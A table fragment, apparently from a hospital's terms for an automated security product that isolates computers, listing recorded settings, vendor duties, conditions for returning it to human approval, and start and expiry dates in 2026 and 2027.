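| Product settings | Name and value of each setting, copied from the live console; other features that can isolate a computer, listed separately |
| Vendor's part | Liability cap and exclusions; notice of model changes; emergency contact; access to logs |
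| Return to approval | 35 wrong isolations in a day; five from one cause within an hour, for that detection; a new model, until it passes the hospital's test |
| Starts | Monday 2 November 2026 |
| Expires | Tuesday 2 November 2027 at 10 a.m., with a reminder a month earlier to the owner and a named deputy |
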